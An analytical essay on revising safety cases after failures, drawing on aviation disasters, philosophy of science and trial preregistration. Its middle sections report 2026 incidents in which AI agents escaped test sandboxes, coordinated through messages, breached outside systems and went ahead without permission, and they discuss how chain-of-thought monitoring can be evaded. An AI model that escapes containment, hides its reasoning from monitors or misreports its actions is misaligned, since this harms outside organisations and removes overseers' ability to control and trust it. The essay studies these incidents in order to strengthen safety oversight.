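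| What happened next | Second loss 16 days after flights resumed | Loss of Challenger, January 1986 | Second crash, March 2019 | One cell vented in January 2014, and the damage did not spread |

The table suggests that what the new argument depends on matters more than whether the cause is known. Nobody knew the root cause for the Comet or the 787, but only the Comet's argument depended on the engineers having guessed it correctly. The immediate cause was much clearer for the 737 MAX, but the argument was weak because it relied on an untested assumption about how people would respond to that cause.

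### Selection by outcome

The Comet, Challenger and the 737 MAX are well documented because people died after someone had explained or accepted an earlier failure. If they had flown safely for decades, no inquiry would have collected the letters, so these cases don't show that weak additions usually lead to disaster. The 787, by contrast, is included because its enclosure later worked.

On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged seals. The Rogers Commission later printed two graphs of seal damage against temperature. The first shows only the flights with damage, which took place at 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, so temperature seems to make little difference. The second includes the flights without damage. All four flights below 65 degrees had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the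 seven flights with damage would have included all four of the cold ones only about 1 time in 300.

Studying only accident inquiries is like having only the first of these graphs. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers add 200 untested assumptions after failures, and that a serious accident follows 10 of them. An inquiry investigates each accident and finds an untested assumption. Someone who read the ten reports might think such assumptions are almost always followed by a serious accident, although 95 per cent of them were not. The reader also couldn't tell whether accidents follow tested assumptions less often.

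### Hindsight

Hindsight also affects how we judge even a single case. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely all along, and knowing it also changed which facts they considered relevant. Similarly, a reader who knows about the Comet's windows will notice that the 1953 test ended with a crack at a window corner, while the important thing to an engineer in February 1954 was the test's 18,000 cycles.

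The Comet inquiry guarded against hindsight by judging de Havilland according to what engineers knew at the time. A reviewer can do something similar by using only documents written before the second failure. On this basis, it seems unfair to blame the Comet committee for not suspecting the cabin. But the Air Safety Board had written that the cause was unknown and might be common to two crashes, so the doubt about returning to service does not depend on hindsight. More than three years before Challenger was lost, NASA had rated the seals as having no backup. Before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA already had its estimate of 15 crashes and its unproven figure for crews.

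This standard can be too lenient as well, because judging engineers only by what they knew rewards them for avoiding tests they could have learned from. The reviewer should also ask what they could have found out in the time available. The airline crews in a simulator and the Comet's engines are two examples.

### What a fair sample would need

To find out whether weak additions are more dangerous, researchers would have to start from the additions and follow what happened next. Civil aviation is a good place to do this because regulators publish their directives with dates. Researchers could take every directive that followed an unexpected failure in a chosen decade, including those forgotten because nothing happened afterwards.

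The researchers would then need people to classify each addition as a patch or a testable addition from the documents available at the time. These people must not know the outcome, which again rules out the famous accidents. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a recurrence and how many flight hours to follow. An aircraft that a regulator grounds or its owners retire after a month should not count as a success, because it has had little opportunity to fail again.

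The sample would have to be large. If related failures follow 10 per cent of patches and 5 per cent of testable additions, the researchers would need about 435 additions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need far more if they counted only catastrophic accidents, which are much rarer. Counting less serious recurrences, such as a cell that vents without causing damage, would make the study easier.

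Even then, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Engineers are more likely to resort to a patch when they can't find the cause of a failure, and those failures may be more likely to recur whatever engineers add to the safety case. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare patches and testable additions made after failures that were about equally hard to diagnose. They would also need records of near misses and minor faults, which organisations investigate less thoroughly than crashes and often don't publish.

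## How have AI developers revised their safety arguments after failures?

Aviation investigators can take years to collect such records, whereas some AI developers now publish them within weeks. Over about ten weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a serious failure, explained it, made a repair and then had another failure. It published much of what it changed during that time.

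### What AI safety cases argue

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, present safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The main claim is usually that the system will not cause some very serious harm, such as a major cyberattack. Developers can support it in three ways, each with its own auxiliary assumption:

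- **The system cannot cause the harm.** This assumes that the tests brought out the best performance the system is capable of.
- **Safeguards prevent the harm.** This assumes that the system has no way round them.
- **The system would not try.** This assumes that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Feakins and colleagues compared the published work on AI safety cases with established safety engineering. They found that AI researchers justify using safety cases by their record in other industries but depart from the methods used there. Most AI safety cases are arguments that a finished model is safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

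They also found that some of the arguments cite evidence for a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. One published example does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The equivalent for the warehouse vehicle would be to attach the log of 4,603 tests to the main claim without mentioning the lighting or the camera. If such a claim fails, nobody can look up which assumption was false, and the authors can decide afterwards what they had been assuming.

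Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. They concede that safety engineers too sometimes fall short of this and produce "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made.

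The recent paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is more careful about what it reuses from an older argument. In its example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. RobotCorp's safety case builds on one that Google DeepMind wrote about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. The new case withdraws the earlier grounds for trusting human oversight of the code, changes the list of defeaters, and raises three challenges about timing: how long people take to respond to a detected problem, how much more capable the model becomes while the claim still applies, and what happens to code in products already shipped. The decision-maker must also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters, so a reviewer could see after a failure which doubts were already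 on record.

### How isolation failed in July

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It runs these tests without some of the safeguards on its public products, because it wants to know what the models can do at their best. OpenAI couldn't argue that the models were incapable of an attack, since the test was meant to find that out. It also had no strong grounds for arguing that they wouldn't try, because it had told them to attack something. Safety therefore depended on the only remaining argument of the three, that the models were isolated in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems.

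OpenAI's published rules said little about this situation. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached the highest risk level, "Critical", and its *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covered released models. A reviewer therefore has to reconstruct the safety argument for the tests. That argument seems to have needed at least three assumptions: that no service available inside the sandbox led to the internet, that models working on separate tasks would not cooperate, and that staff would stop a test if something went wrong.

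All three were false before the main incident began, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. By 26 May, *agents* (models that act by using software tools) had reached the internet through a shared service and were leaving messages there for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it.

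Over the next day, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the escape routes its engineers had found. The repair seemed to work at first, because three early attempts to get out failed. The tests resumed on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again, this time through a flaw that nobody had known about.

The decision to resume had depended on OpenAI's list of routes being complete, just as the Comet's return to service had depended on the committee's list of causes. OpenAI's list was even less likely to be complete, because the agents were looking for routes that were not on it.

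Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material to help with their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and made the connection public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to an "outlier scenario" in which some of the tasks were impossible, the models had learned to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

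Good evidence supports the part of the explanation about impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI could also check the explanation by removing the unsolved tasks and running the test again. If the explanation is right, agents should look for a way out much less often.

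Calling the scenario an outlier is closer to addition A, the claim that the vehicle's miss was a one-off. If OpenAI is right, similar behaviour should be rare elsewhere. But its report describes an agent trying to get out in May while working on a spreadsheet. It also shows that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs for the main model involved. They sometimes earned a reward for this, which would have encouraged them to continue. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the early signs the company missed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of those signs could have triggered an earlier response.

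OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ordinary use in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing and for publishing the details, but objected that people now expect models to get round their restrictions and respond only when this causes practical problems for a planned release.

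OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. Their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not May, June or the repair of 5 and 6 July. Because the analysis covers a single week, it can show in detail what happened then but not whether that week was unusual.

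The right fix also depends on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI thinks they wanted solutions to copy. But if some of them were trying to find out how the test was scored, they might have searched even when their task was solvable. Removing the impossible tasks would then help less than if OpenAI is right.

### August's repairs and September's test

In August OpenAI made two main additions to its safety argument. First, it would strengthen isolation by running high-risk work inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. Second, it would widen monitoring by using automated systems to watch models that use tools and alert staff to suspicious activity, with a target of 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitoring adds an estimated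 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks while it made the changes.

The monitoring came with a new rule. If staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule would probably have changed what happened in June, when staff knew the alert was genuine and let the test continue anyway.

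OpenAI claims in its report that the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company later replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The engineers who designed the system already knew about the July incident, so by Worrall's rule the replay is only a weak test of the system.

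A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training found a mistake in the network settings and used it to contact a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The event was therefore evidence against the stronger isolation and for the monitoring. The 787's new battery system had a similarly mixed result in 2014, when prevention failed but containment worked.

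The evidence for the monitoring is still weak. By the same reasoning as for the warehouse tests, one detection in one attempt supports only a detection rate above 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To support a rate of 90 per cent, the monitors would need to catch 29 escapes in a row. Counting real escapes can also overstate the detection rate, because an escape that the monitors miss may never be discovered. OpenAI could avoid both problems by staging escapes and counting how many the monitors catch.

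In its August report, OpenAI promised to cut off "high-risk or untrusted" work but didn't define those words, so it might have been able to defend the isolation claim by saying that the September run was neither. Instead, it treated the event as a failure and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had warned in the August report that a group of agents might find and exploit a single misconfiguration, but its new controls didn't prevent this kind of failure.

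### Guidelines, and then several layers

On 28 September OpenAI published a first set of guidelines for safety cases about training, titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, can continue. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

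The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines. Under these, developers should check the training tasks, penalise models that exploit flaws in them, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines also cover dissent and approval by senior staff. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover a model in everyday use inside the company.

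Most of the guidelines are instructions to developers and don't predict how a model will behave, so nothing a model does could refute them. An inspector could catch a developer that continued a run without the documents, but a developer could follow every guideline and still have another escape. The blogger thezvi calls the list good in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give a reviewer more data, since attempts are presumably more common than successes.

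In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Still, OpenAI had a requirement on the model itself, and it withheld the model that failed instead of relaxing the requirement.

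OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control breaks down, it blocks the models until somebody restores it.

Later that month OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access, using simulated websites and stored copies of web pages. It had first set teams of agents to escape from their sandboxes, and they had found a series of weaknesses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether separating data centres from the internet was worthwhile for a company acting alone, since research teams would practically have to move into the buildings. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει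 τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports the announcement and his doubts.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) drew the general lesson that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It described four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training, however, the company still relies heavily on sandboxing because it can't yet depend on the models to behave well.

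A safety argument that relies on several layers of safeguards works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there are three layers, and each fails 1 time in 20. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 8,000. But if a single cause defeats all of them 1 time in 100, the combined failure rate is slightly more than 1 in 100, however good each layer is separately. A model that could both break out of its sandbox and interfere with its monitors would be such a cause. In its August report, OpenAI calls for controls that are independent of one another and warns that models may attack them.

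OpenAI tests the new arrangement by having its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This is a severe test in Mayo's sense if the attacking models are at least as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain. Training is meant to produce a more capable model than the last, so a sandbox that contained the model at the start of a run may not contain it at the end. The September guidelines deal with this partly by recommending that developers test the sandbox by having versions of the model saved during training attack it.

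| Addition in 2026 | What it forbade | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early July: block the known routes out | Escape by those routes | Agents found another route within two days |
| August: July was an "outlier scenario" | Frequent similar behaviour elsewhere, though with no number attached | A model in training got out in September |
| August: stronger isolation | Any route to the internet for high-risk work | The September escape refuted it, if that run counted as high-risk |
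| August: wider monitoring | An escape without a prompt alert | The September alert came within 15 minutes |
| 28 September: guidelines | Continuing a training run without safety documents | A model's behaviour can't refute them |
| October and November: no live internet in frontier training, and several layers | Any live connection during such training | Too recent to judge |

The October rule is the easiest of these to refute, because a single connection from a frontier training run to a live website would disprove it, and nobody would have to judge whether the run was high-risk. OpenAI's later statements about isolation are both stricter and more precise than its earlier ones.

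### "The test was misconfigured"

Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during security tests, and both blamed misconfigured tests. Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Kovacs, an editor at the news site SecurityWeek, notes that all of these incidents involved testing by the same firm, Irregular, which has begun to publish reports on the causes.

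One firm ran all the tests, which is some evidence for the explanation. If the models were the only problem, similar incidents should also occur in tests that others set up. Similar incidents did occur at OpenAI, although its models had to break through the isolation first.

The explanation can mean two things, which lead to different predictions. It may mean only that the models could reach real systems because somebody had left a connection open. If so, a properly isolated test will not affect anyone outside it. This is almost certainly true, but it follows from the definition of "properly isolated", so we learn nothing about the models from it. It also doesn't cover tests that are meant to be isolated but aren't, as happened with OpenAI's July tests.

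The companies may instead mean that the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. This is a testable claim about the models. It predicts that a model will leave a system alone if it has clear signs that the system belongs to someone outside the test. Researchers could check this in a closed simulation containing imitation companies that the model has no permission to attack. In half of the runs, the model would get clear signs that these companies were real and outside the test. If it attacked them equally often in both halves, confusion would not explain the attacks.

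No such comparison seems to be public for the Claude or Meta models. The closest published check is one OpenAI ran on its own models. After the July incident, the company built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when the model had the instructions and software that customers' versions use. The setup can therefore greatly change what a model does, but those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and it may obey them without having been confused about what was real.

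Another explanation, from a SecurityWeek headline, is that conflicting test goals pushed Claude agents into harmful behaviour. Bad instructions and an open connection are both faults in the test, but they need different repairs. If a report calls both "misconfiguration", readers can't tell which repair to look for.

Even if every incident did begin with a configuration error, people configure the tests and will make mistakes again. OpenAI's August report says that security gaps often come from human error or from several small changes that seem unrelated. A safety case that assumes a correct configuration therefore needs an estimate of how often the configuration is wrong, just as the manufacturer of the warehouse vehicle can't leave dirty lenses out of its miss rate. Anthropic doesn't appear to be relying on better configuration alone. According to InfoCom, it began restricting its newest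 models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own decision.

### Can people monitor what a model writes?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Monitors check it for signs of misbehavior, so the monitoring argument assumes that a model planning something harmful will usually reveal it there or in its actions. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability* for how well this kind of monitoring works. For example, a model that cheats is easier to monitor if its chain of thought mentions the plan to cheat.

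The July incident gives this assumption some support. OpenAI found that the models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. However, investigators found many of these cases by searching the written reasoning, a method that would miss any deception the models didn't write about.

Training can also make the assumption false. Suppose a grader reads the chain of thought and lowers a model's score whenever that reasoning reveals cheating. The score can then improve either because the model stops cheating or because its reasoning stops revealing the cheating, and it doesn't show which happened. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. Following this recommendation removes one way for the assumption to become false, but doesn't test whether it is true.

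OpenAI's August monitoring also depends less on what models write. Its first layer looks for patterns in a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text. Other models then examine the reasoning and actions, and can review the whole sequence. Checking internal activity helps if the patterns still appear when the model doesn't write a confession, which is another assumption that needs testing.

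Engineers could test the monitoring argument directly by collecting cases of cheating confirmed by logs and counting how often the model's reasoning mentions the cheating. If the share fell from 95 per cent in one model to 80 per cent in the next, the developer would know that the argument was getting weaker before any failure had occurred.

OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It has also proposed making monitorability the first safety check that AI developers share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal leaves open what score a model would need and how developers would measure it. As with "low sun" in addition B, no one can say that a model has failed the requirement until it includes a number.

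## Why is the author's own judgement of an addition weak evidence?

OpenAI wrote the explanation of its own models' escape in July 2026, just as the manufacturer's engineers wrote addition C. Some philosophers would say that it makes no difference who wrote an explanation, because glare either blinds the camera or doesn't. The objection applies to any rule that considers how somebody arrived at a hypothesis. Jarrett Leplin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions have much to do with the theory's standing.

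The objection is right about whether the assumption is true, and about evidence that a reviewer can examine directly, such as a lamp test that she watches. But the reader of a safety case usually has to take some things on trust as well. The manufacturer says that glare is the best explanation, that its engineers looked properly at the others, and that the filter is enough. On these points the reader may have only the engineers' judgement, and its value as evidence depends on how they reached it. If they would have reached the same judgement whether or not it was true, the reader can learn nothing from it even when it is correct, just as nobody can learn the temperature of a 20-degree room from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

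### Explanations that would have come anyway

Suppose a reviewer thinks the repaired vehicle is as likely as not to meet its claim. The manufacturer then sends her an explanation of the miss that leaves the claim intact. Write S for "the vehicle meets its claim" and X for "the manufacturer produces an explanation that saves the claim". Suppose also that:

> P(X given S) = 0.95
> P(X given not S) = 0.90
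> New odds on S = old odds on S × 0.95 / 0.90

The manufacturer has a product to sell and engineers who are good at finding explanations, so it would almost certainly have found one whether or not S is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.06, which raises the probability of S from 50 per cent to 51.

If the manufacturer gave up its claim in 80 per cent of the cases where a vehicle was unsafe, the second probability would be 0.20, and the same explanation would raise the probability of S to 83 per cent. The two versions of the example differ in how often the engineers would have defended an unsafe vehicle, but the engineers may be equally sincere in both.

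By the same numbers, a reviewer learns more from an admission than from a defence. The chance that the manufacturer produces no explanation is 0.05 if the vehicle meets its claim and 0.10 if it doesn't. If the manufacturer admits it can't explain the miss, the reviewer's probability that the vehicle meets its claim therefore falls from 50 per cent to 33. OpenAI's decision to treat the September escape as a failure was informative for the same reason.

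Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but an author's history gives some idea of them. If a company has had twelve failures and has never withdrawn or narrowed a claim, 0.90 is probably too low, unless all twelve systems were safe.

A safety case can be uninformative in this way from the start. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. Hawkins quotes him calling it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and demanding that safety cases manage risk instead of assuming safety. Authors who assume that an aircraft is safe will write that it is safe whether or not it is, which makes the ratio 1.

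### When the author matters

An author with a stake in the outcome can still produce a good explanation. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that if scientists build a hypothesis to fit some data, the fit was certain "no matter what" and so does not support the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mayo's reply that "no matter what" can mean either "whatever the data had been" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true". A teacher who calculates the average of her pupils' test scores will get a figure that fits the scores whatever they are, but a false figure would not fit the scores she has.

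Mayo applies this to the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Two results supported Einstein's theory and a third seemed to refute it. The astronomers rejected the third on the assumption that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument. The assumption was convenient, but Mayo considers it legitimate because it had passed a severe test. Robert Hudson disputes this on historical grounds. For the vehicle, the lamp test can serve as the severe test, so the reviewer needn't rely on the engineers' opinion.

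Maher's thought experiment helps show when a reader needs to know about the author. Two people write down the same irregular sequence of 100 coin tosses. The first person has already watched 99 of the tosses, while the second writes before the tossing starts. The first 99 entries turn out to be correct. Most of us would trust the second person more about the last toss. She probably has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

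Marc Lange changed one detail, making heads and tails alternate. If both people expect this to continue, we trust them about equally, because we can see the pattern ourselves and no longer need to know how either of them found it.

A reviewer who can check every step of an argument, as in the situation Lange describes, can ignore the author. She can seldom check every step of a whole safety case, because the engineers know the equipment better than she does. On the points she can't check, she needs to know whether the engineers' method works, and explanations written after the event are poor evidence of that.

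### How knowing the result affects the explanation

Lipton (1998), in *The Philosophy of Science*, thinks the common comparison of prediction with archery confuses the theory with the theorist. In that comparison, one boy hits a bullseye while his brother shoots at a barn and paints a bullseye around the arrow, and we give only the first boy credit. A scientist who fits a theory to known data takes no risk of embarrassment, but different data would have refuted that theory just as they would have refuted a prediction.

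Lipton's fudging argument is better. Scientists want a theory to be simple and to fit varied evidence, and these aims conflict. A scientist who knows the result may, perhaps subconsciously, complicate the theory to make it fit. One who doesn't know the result has no reason to do this and wouldn't know which complication to add. Lipton compares the scientist who doesn't know the result to a doctor in a double-blind trial, who judges patients more reliably because he doesn't know which received the drug.

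Readers sometimes notice when an added assumption complicates a theory. Chemists once believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and when some materials turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists can misjudge how well such a repair fits the rest of a theory. In Lipton's terms, the *assessed support* for a hypothesis may differ from its *objective support*. A reader who suspects this can treat the author's knowledge of the result as a warning.

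A safety case can hide much smaller adjustments than negative weight. Suppose the engineers want to say how much light blinds the camera. They can measure the light in four places, average it over four different periods and choose among four light meters, which gives 64 definitions of brightness. They know that the afternoon of the miss has to come out above the limit and the clean tests below it. If only three definitions give that result, the engineers may come to find one of them the most natural. The reviewer sees a single sensible definition in the revised document and can't tell that 61 of the 64 would have contradicted the explanation.

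Lipton describes a temptation but doesn't measure how often scientists give in to it. Keynes explained differently why predictions seem to count for more. He thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has some earlier knowledge in its favour, and that this knowledge provides the extra support. On either view, the reviewer should ask the engineers what grounds they had, before the miss, for suspecting glare.

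### Open and hidden revisions

In *HARKing*, the psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) defines "hypothesizing after the results are known" as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. He cites survey data suggesting that many researchers do this and many consider it wrong, but he leaves open whether it does more harm than good.

The fault lies in concealing that a hypothesis was formed after the results were known. The Embassy of Good Science's *Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing)* accepts such hypotheses if researchers disclose when they formed them and draw on theory as well as the results. If an engineer writes, "After the miss we compared 20 recorded quantities and found that the light was unusually bright," a reader can allow for the other 19 comparisons. A reader who is told only of "the known sensitivity of the camera to glare" will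 not know to allow for them.

Rubin, who has criticised parts of Kerr's case, separates three kinds of undisclosed revision. He thinks researchers may never construct a new hypothesis from the results and present it as an old one. They may always retrieve a hypothesis that somebody had already published, since the results can't have shaped it. They may leave out a hypothesis that failed only if they tested it poorly and it has no bearing on their conclusions. By Rubin's rules, the manufacturer could take a brightness limit from an old data sheet after the miss. But if it had first blamed a flickering lamp, and a good test had ruled that out, it would have to report the failed explanation.

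Safety cases make concealment easy, because authors usually write them in the present tense, which loses the order of events even when nobody lies.

### Does committing in advance change the results?

Some evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have had to change how they choose a clinical trial's *primary outcome*, the measurement they say they will use to judge the treatment. If they can choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measurement makes the treatment look best. Public registration is meant to stop this by making them name the primary outcome beforehand.

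*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the NHLBI, a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

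In 12 of the 25 later trials, some measurement related to heart disease other than the primary one showed a significant benefit. Without registration, researchers could have presented those measurements as primary, and about half of the later trials could have counted as successes, which is close to the earlier share.

Registration may not have caused the fall. It began for every trial at the same time, so comparing earlier and later trials can't separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer a cause, and note that ordinary care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin think tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, since 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo.

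The earlier trials on their list also seem to have relied more on intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. On a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used such a measure to assess the treatment, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share with a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in measures can't explain most of the fall.

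Psychologists have tried a stricter form of commitment, the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported 44 per cent of the hypotheses in the registered reports and 96 per cent of those in the ordinary papers.

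This gap may have arisen because researchers adjusted their hypotheses or analyses in ordinary papers, or because journals turned away papers with negative results. Selective publication alone would explain it if negative results were about 30 times less likely than positive ones to be published. Researchers may also choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the gap, but their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

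Registration has a weaker record when no journal reviews the plan first. The average share of positive results was 69 per cent in 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68 per cent in 193 similar studies without preregistration, so filing a plan may achieve little by itself.

None of this evidence comes from safety engineering, but it shows that skilled researchers, apparently working in good faith, report far fewer successes in some settings where they have committed themselves beforehand. There is no obvious reason to expect engineers to differ.

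### What an author can write down

A manufacturer can adopt similar habits without waiting for a regulator to require them. The simplest is to keep a dated copy of every version of the safety case and to state in each new version which failure prompted the change. A reviewer can then check whether anyone doubted the camera before the miss.

The manufacturer can also file its predictions before each test. For the lamp test, the entry might read:

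> We filed this on 2 March, before the test. Without a filter, the camera gives no usable image above 40,000 lux. We measure light at the lens with meter no. 2 and average it over half a second. One usable image in 10 runs at 45,000 lux would count against this claim.

The third line matters as much as the second because it commits the engineers to one of the 64 definitions. If the prediction comes true, the reviewer has evidence that doesn't depend on the engineers' willingness to give up their claim.

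A list of the explanations that the engineers considered and dropped is less familiar. An invented example:

| Explanation of the miss | What the engineers checked | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering lamp in the aisle | Ran the vehicle under the same lamp 50 times | Dropped; no misses |
| Dust on the lens | Inspected the lens that evening | Dropped; the lens was clean |
| Recent software update | Replayed the last images through the old software | Dropped; it missed the person too |
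| Glare | Lamp test | Kept; the camera failed |

From this list, the reviewer can see how many explanations the engineers tried before they settled on glare, and can disagree with them. For example, she might object that replaying the images tests only the update, and that the old software may have had the same fault.

Hawkins recommends keeping the history of challenges and replies for a similar reason, so that readers can see why the authors chose their argument. He warns that showing all of it would bury the argument about risk, so he suggests keeping it in a separate view that readers can open when they need it.

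### What the records leave unsolved

The author still chooses which predictions to file. Scientists also choose which predictions to test, and Lipton counts this in favour of prediction, because a scientist who wants to convince colleagues will choose tests that would give strong support. But a manufacturer that wants approval may prefer tests it is sure to pass. It can also run the lamp test on Monday and file the prediction on Tuesday, and the filing date won't show that the engineers already knew the result.

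Filing a prediction can also tempt people to make the data fit it. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation is better in this respect, because people who already have the data when they form a hypothesis are less likely to have manipulated the data to suit it. An engineer who has publicly predicted that the camera will fail may be quick to call a blurred image unusable. It would help if the person judging the images didn't know which result the manufacturer predicted.

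A list of dropped explanations cannot include any that nobody thought of, and its authors may leave out others. A short list may mean that the engineers found the cause quickly, or that they stopped looking once they had found a convenient explanation.

Heart researchers also had less control over their records than the manufacturer has, because they filed their plans in a public register. Many major journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. A manufacturer that keeps its predictions on its own server can delete the ones that failed, so somebody else needs to hold a copy and compare it with the published safety case.

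## What does an independent assessment require?

If a regulator keeps a copy of the manufacturer's predictions, nobody can delete the ones that failed, but somebody still has to judge the explanation. An *independent assessor* is a person or body that judges the safety case and neither wrote it nor depends on its acceptance. Independence requires several separate arrangements, and a manufacturer can easily provide only some of them. The table shows what could happen to addition C, the glare explanation with its filter, if one of them were missing.

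| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the manufacturer appoints and pays the assessor | The manufacturer hires whoever accepted its last explanation |
| Access to raw incident data and earlier versions | The assessor sees the light reading but not the 19 other quantities the engineers checked, and can't tell what the safety case used to claim |
| Freedom to choose the tests | The manufacturer offers the bright lamp but not the dim aisle |
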